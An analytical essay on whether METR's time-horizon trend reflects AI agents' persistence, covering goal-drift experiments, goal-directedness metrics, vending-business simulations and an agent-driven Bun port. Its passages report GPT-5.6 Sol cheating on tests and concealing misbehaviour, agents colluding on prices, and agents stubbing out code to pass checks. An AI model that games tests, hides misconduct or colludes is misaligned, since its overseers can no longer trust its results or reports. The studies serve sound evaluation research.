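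METR staff defended the trend in reply to shash42. One showed that a different curve still produced exponential growth. In another reply, in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, staff conceded that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but pointed to six years of earlier growth and to exponential trends in other datasets. These are good reasons to believe that time horizons have grown quickly, but neither the replies nor the original post addresses whether the growth comes from greater persistence.

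Shash42 also doubted that success declined steadily with length once tasks of less than a minute were left out. Someone reran METR's analysis without them. The slope barely changed, but human time now explained about half of the variation in tasks' average success rates, down from 83%. A member of METR replied that narrowing the range of lengths is bound to have this effect. If every task took 47 minutes, length could not explain any of the variation. This is correct, but it also means that much of the apparent strength of the relationship comes from the very short tasks, which provide almost no evidence about staying on course.

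### Typical tasks and random tasks

Jonas Moss's model allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and estimates by how much. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a sizeable share of the tasks are as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

Moss's 80% horizons are much longer for tasks of typical difficulty than for tasks chosen at random, but his 50% horizons are the same for both.

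The next table uses invented numbers to show why. A third of the tasks are as hard as typical tasks of the same length, a third are only as hard as typical tasks one tenth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long. The agent has a T50 of one hour, and its odds of success halve with each doubling of length.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
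|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes for typical tasks but only six minutes for tasks chosen at random. At short lengths, the agent already succeeds on nearly all the easy tasks, so they can't make up for its failures on the hard ones.

Moss found a larger gap, roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated 21.1 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's 15 minutes. He first argued that METR's figures describe typical tasks and so greatly overstate what agents can do with 80% reliability. METR staff replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard together, so its figures are closer to those for random tasks. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's figures describe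 typical tasks, though he thought they did not clearly match either definition.

Moss's very low estimates may also be partly due to errors in the human times. If an expert records a ten-hour task as taking two hours, his model treats it as an unusually hard two-hour task. A statistician who works with METR handled measured and estimated times separately and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. But if tasks of equal length differ this much in difficulty, an agent's failure on a long task is weak evidence that the length caused the failure.

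### When length hardly matters

The link between human time and success is weaker in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, examines benchmarks ranging from school mathematics contests to self-driving cars. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, models did much worse on problems that take people longer. METR suspects this is because the hard problems differ from the easy ones in more than length.

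On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the relationship between how long a question takes people and how well a model does on it appeared strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did almost as well on the questions that take people longest as on the rest. METR does not think a time horizon is meaningful in such cases.

Questions about videos were a more extreme example. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. If this decline continued, the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Video length is not the same as human time, since a person can skip through a video. Even so, METR's explanation applies to other tasks too. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short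 video.

On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, agents' time horizons were about 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. The benchmark OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that keeps missing the right button will have a short time horizon however consistently it pursues its goal. Inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the short horizons, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure.

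Epoch AI, a research institute, contrasted AI systems' failures on OSWorld tasks with their ability to search long texts. People typically needed about 112 seconds for an OSWorld task, and the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40% of the tasks. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR would not count such a search as a long task, because many people could divide the text between them and search it at the same time. Excluding these searches makes METR's tasks better tests of persistence, but it requires METR to judge how closely the parts of a task depend on one another, which cannot be determined from human time alone.

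The largest study of other work found a much weaker relationship between task length and success than METR did. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a US government list of occupational tasks. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long an example would take and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and the models succeeded 60% of the time.

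At that success rate, making a task ten times as long lowered success by only about 6.6 percentage points. The effect of length was not statistically significant in half of the 22 job families, including law. When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data, they found a slope four times as steep. The table shows the effect of this difference.

| | Mertens and colleagues' tasks | METR's tasks |
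|---|---|---|
| Fall in the log-odds of success when tasks become ten times as long | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Success on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% |
| Increase in time horizon if success rises from 60% to 70% at every length that starts at 60% | 43 times | 2.6 times |

The last row assumes that the curve moves up without changing its slope. When task length hardly affects success, a modest improvement then increases the time horizon enormously, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate.

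The study's fitted curve reaches 50% at roughly 100 hours of human time, although most of the models had METR time horizons of a few hours or less. No model worked towards a goal for anything like 100 hours. Each responded to a short, self-contained task description in at most 700 words. The word limit is also a reason to doubt that the answers replaced all the work a person would do in that time. The study excluded tasks that required opening files or repeatedly consulting other people.

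Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may be steeper where longer tasks involve longer chains of steps that all have to be right. If so, METR's steep slope is evidence that its longer tasks require an agent to complete longer chains of steps without a fatal mistake. But the slope would also be steeper if longer tasks required rarer skills. Errors in the workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, because the estimates would have to be off by a factor of about 5.5 in the median case.

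### Surprises, other people and unclear instructions

Soares's argument concerns work in which unforeseen obstacles keep appearing. METR's tasks contain some surprises, such as a fix that reveals another bug, but METR designed them to be self-contained and clearly specified. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work is often different. It is seldom scored automatically and may involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

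Tasks with these missing features would test goal coherence better. A colleague might misunderstand the plan or ask for something that conflicts with it, so the agent would have to decide which request served the original aim. When instructions are unclear, an agent has to work out what the user wants and keep to that interpretation unless it has a good reason to revise it. When a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file, the agent can't rely on trial and error.

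None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth exchange with a person. METR points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration, so it is unclear what a time horizon of three years would mean. The agent might need regular feedback from a manager during that time, or it might need none. The original collection included five tasks in which the agent had to write code that would withstand an adversary, but this is only a small part of dealing with other agents.

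Kwa and colleagues tested whether such features matter by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Soares's argument would predict this if messier tasks require more reorientation, but they may also require more knowledge or give agents less useful feedback. METR later found that agents' success rates were also substantially lower when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

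Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have made its results on more realistic software tasks its main finding, and that its work would then have had much less impact. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had stalled. The objection therefore weakens claims about what agents can do now more than it weakens claims about the trend.

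METR defends the trend on similar grounds. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the human times would have little effect on the long-run doubling time of six or seven months. METR is less sure about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. It also acknowledges that it tends to choose tasks that models are likely to master within a year or two, and that developers can train models on almost any task a program can score.

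The improvement on messier tasks is the best evidence in METR's data that agents have become better at handling the kind of obstacles Soares described. This evidence is limited because even the messier tasks came with written instructions and an automatic score, and an agent could improve on them by becoming more skilled without becoming more persistent.

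## Does success show that the agent kept to its goal?

An agent can pass a task without keeping to its goal, or fail despite keeping to it. In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to make a program faster without changing its output. A scoring program then times the new version and checks its output on a few sample inputs. The run could go in four ways.

| What the agent did | Example | Score |
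|---|---|---|
| Kept to the goal and succeeded | It found a faster method, noticed that the method corrupted some results, and repaired it. | Pass |
| Drifted or was lucky, but succeeded | It spent most of the run tidying unrelated code, but one early change happened to be enough. | Pass |
| Kept to the goal and failed | It tried one approach after another but didn't know the technique it needed. | Fail |
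| Steadily pursued something else | It found the sample inputs and stored the right answers to them, leaving the program as slow as before on anything else. | Pass, unless a reviewer notices |

A time horizon depends only on how many runs pass, so it would grow even if agents only got better at finding the sample inputs. Luck is less likely to explain success on the longest tasks, since an agent that has strayed from its goal seldom produces eight hours' worth of working code by accident.

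Weak models often keep pursuing a goal they can't reach. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measured how often agents that operate a computer pursue a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. On average, the models showed this intention 80.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed it 84.4% of the time but completed the task only 21.1% of the time. A low success rate is therefore compatible with a strong tendency to pursue the assigned goal, though these runs lasted at most 15 steps and can't show whether the model would have persisted for hours.

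### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found what looks like steady pursuit of something other than the assigned goal when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

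The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | T50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so if time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

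Each rule rests on a different assumption about the goal. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the goal includes the limits the task's designer had in mind, such as not looking up the answer. The 11.3-hour figure then measures what the model achieves without cheating when it is free to cheat. This rule can understate the model's skill, because a model that cheats on a problem it could have solved honestly gets the same score as one that could not solve it.

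If METR leaves out the runs with cheating, it doesn't have to decide what the model was pursuing in them. But the result is a fair estimate of honest ability only if those runs were otherwise similar to the rest. That is doubtful, because cheating helps a model most when it can't find an honest solution. If the model cheated mostly in those cases, leaving the runs out removes many that would have ended in honest failure, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

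Counting cheating as success assumes that the goal was a passing score, however the model obtained it. The resulting time horizon is 270 hours, which is nearly seven full-time working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Even if a passing score was the goal, the figure doesn't measure how long the model can pursue it, because an agent may be able to trick the scoring program in ten minutes on a task that takes a person 30 hours to solve honestly.

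It isn't certain that the model was pursuing a score. Some of the cheating took several steps. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, which is hard to explain as an accident. However, METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. The model may have misread the instructions to mean that only passing the tests mattered, and so pursued the assigned goal as it understood it. Researchers could check by explicitly forbidding each exploit and seeing whether the model looked for another.

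METR's tests focused on the model's capabilities rather than its goals. METR did see the model conceal misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that this was overt enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous evidence about models' goals.

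Agents can also persist together towards an aim that nobody set them, as OpenAI agents under test did in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Tests of goal drift

Researchers can test goal pursuit more directly by giving an agent one goal, pressuring it to pursue another and recording each choice. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's standing instructions (the system prompt) set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. Some stocks served that goal and others served a competing one, such as maximising profit. Each step was a quarter of trading. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful rivals pushed the agent towards the competing goal without ordering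 it to switch.

The drift score is the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. A human manager might also change course after so many complaints, so some of this drift may reflect a judgement about what the employer really wanted. When the prompt told the agents that the assigned goal was their only one, drift almost disappeared.

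Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents could return to a goal. They told the agents to pursue profit until the fund met a certain target, and then to minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few of the stocks it had bought earlier. The other models also tended to drift more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

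Returning to a goal is better evidence of goal pursuit than resisting pressure to abandon it. An agent can resist pressure by repeating what it did last quarter, but to return to a goal it must do something different from everything in its recent history.

Other experiments suggest that agents do rely on repetition. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of these sentences. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models keeping a running total. But most of the correlations behind the repetition explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

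Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. During 30 steps of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing the right goal.

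In the hardest version, the instructions required a switch from low emissions to profit after 32 steps. GPT-4o-mini failed to switch properly, and a new model replaced it ten steps after the switch was due. Of the replacement models, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. Unclear instructions may explain some of these failures. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini drifted only when the prompt omitted the fact that the budget included existing stocks.

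An agent may also look steady because it has failed to register a change in its goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version with reasoning was much better at switching. Qwen3-235B was probably continuing whatever pattern was in its context, because it also went along with the drift of the agent it took over from when that meant abandoning profit. Judged only by their trades, the two models that failed to switch could seem strongly attached to profit.

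### Effort compared with ability

An agent that fails may have done its best, or it may not have used abilities that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing an agent's result with the result its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

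Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The agent's abilities should let it reach 18 cm, but it reaches 17 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. An agent whose abilities only allow 17 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the agent had to measure blocks with an inaccurate ruler and then build a tower from the two tallest. It could measure each block any number of times to improve its estimate. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task.

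Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so, although it had the ability. A pass/fail score would not distinguish this failure of goal pursuit from a lack of skill.

On another task, the agent had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. No model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their abilities allowed. Their failures mostly occurred despite steady pursuit of the goal. GPT-4o, by contrast, was nearly perfect at building towers when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models on the whole task.

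The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Measured goal-directedness also roughly matched the results of a persistence test in which a tower fell and the agent could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models were an exception. Encouraging models to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but one model given this prompt still fell well short of its abilities.

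The method has several weaknesses. It assumes that a model knows how to combine the parts of a task. Every task except the falling tower involved at most five blocks. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. And a model that stops measuring early may be following its training to finish quickly, so a low score for the assigned goal might reflect steady pursuit of a different one.

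*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns that consistent failure may come from limited ability. It also tests whether information about the goal can be read from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Such tests could help show whether a failing agent still represents its goal, though a model can represent a goal without acting on it.

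### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test whether agents can keep simple work going for much longer. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. Each job is easy, so a failure is more likely than on METR's harder tasks to mean that the agent lost track.

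The table gives results for four of the models, from five runs each, and for one person who did the task once.

| | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

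In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and sales throughout and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it thought an order had arrived before it had, failed to restock the machine and wrongly concluded that the business had collapsed. It announced that the business was closed, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. The run began to fail because of a factual mistake, but the agent then gave up its goal.

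The agent received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history at each step, though it could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when the context window filled up and when the runs failed, so a full context window doesn't seem to explain the failures by itself.

Epoch AI describes a later version, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end of each run, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

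Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version of a vending simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have forgotten the agreement, or it may have planned to persuade its rivals to keep their prices high and then undercut them, which is a sensible way to make money. Its final balance can't show which of these happened.

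Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored much lower than Opus 4.7 but was more aligned than earlier Claude models. If Opus 4.8 passed up profitable but dishonest deals, its lower balance would not mean it was worse at keeping to a goal. The summary doesn't establish whether this is why it scored lower.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It links performance measures to what agents do at individual sites and examines how performance changes over time. Other recent business simulations attribute gains and losses to particular actions. Such records could distinguish an agent that lost money because it stopped restocking from one that kept restocking but set bad prices.

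### Where the persistence came from in the Bun port

A project may succeed over many days without any one agent persisting throughout. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. In 11 days, about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out tasks and reviews the results, produced a version that passed all of Bun's tests. Sumner was the only engineer, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this is not an independent account.

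Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, hundreds of times the longest time horizon METR can reliably measure. But the project consisted of many smaller jobs. Sumner's estimate averages about four hours of human work for each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files, well within the time horizons of the best agents in 2026.

The model contributed the programming skill. It translated the files, reviewed the translations and fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the new code from compiling. It also turned a three-hour discussion with Sumner into a translation guide for the other agents, and edited the workflows when he asked.

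The scaffold tracked the remaining work using lists of untranslated files, then compiler errors, then failing tests. One agent made each change, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. An agent could do its part without keeping the whole project in mind.

Sumner chose the goal and the overall method, and stepped in when the agents strayed. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This met the immediate target but defeated the purpose of the port. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read much of the code, checked that the tests were really running, and decided when to adopt the new version.

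The port passed the whole test suite without skipping or deleting any tests, but introduced 19 known faults. One came from a limit that the new code set at 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. That never happened, and real projects ran into the limit. Each agent could finish its own job without anyone carrying out the plan in the comment.

The project is strong evidence that a model, a scaffold and an engineer can together pursue a goal for 11 days. It is much weaker evidence about the model alone, since Sumner deliberately did more than just tell the model to rewrite Bun.

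### Which measures have grown with time horizons

Resistance to drift has grown along with time horizons, at least on the stock-trading test. The models that showed almost no drift in 2026 were newer and generally more capable than those Arike and colleagues tested. METR estimated a T50 of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a close relative of GPT-5.1, the most resistant model. But the newer study also used a more explicit prompt, and none of its models belongs to the generation with time horizons of 12 hours or more. The basic test can't show much further improvement because scores are close to zero, and Arike and colleagues advised against using it to compare future models.

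Earnings in the vending simulations have also risen overall, though unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in 2025, and Claude Opus 5 earned $11,182 in 2026. The two simulations had different rules, so the ratio of these figures does not measure an improvement in persistence. Better pricing alone could produce part of the increase.

Goal-directedness relative to ability has not been tracked over time as time horizons have. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that goal-directedness was not strongly related to capability. Repeating their tests on agents with much longer time horizons would be useful because a growing T50 could come from greater ability, greater effort or both.

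METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier public models, so cheating may be increasing. But METR's report on the model doesn't give the rates, which depend partly on the instructions and on how well reviewers detect cheating.

None of these measures covers goals that persist from one assignment to the next, because the drift and goal-directedness studies tested only goals that researchers put in the prompt.
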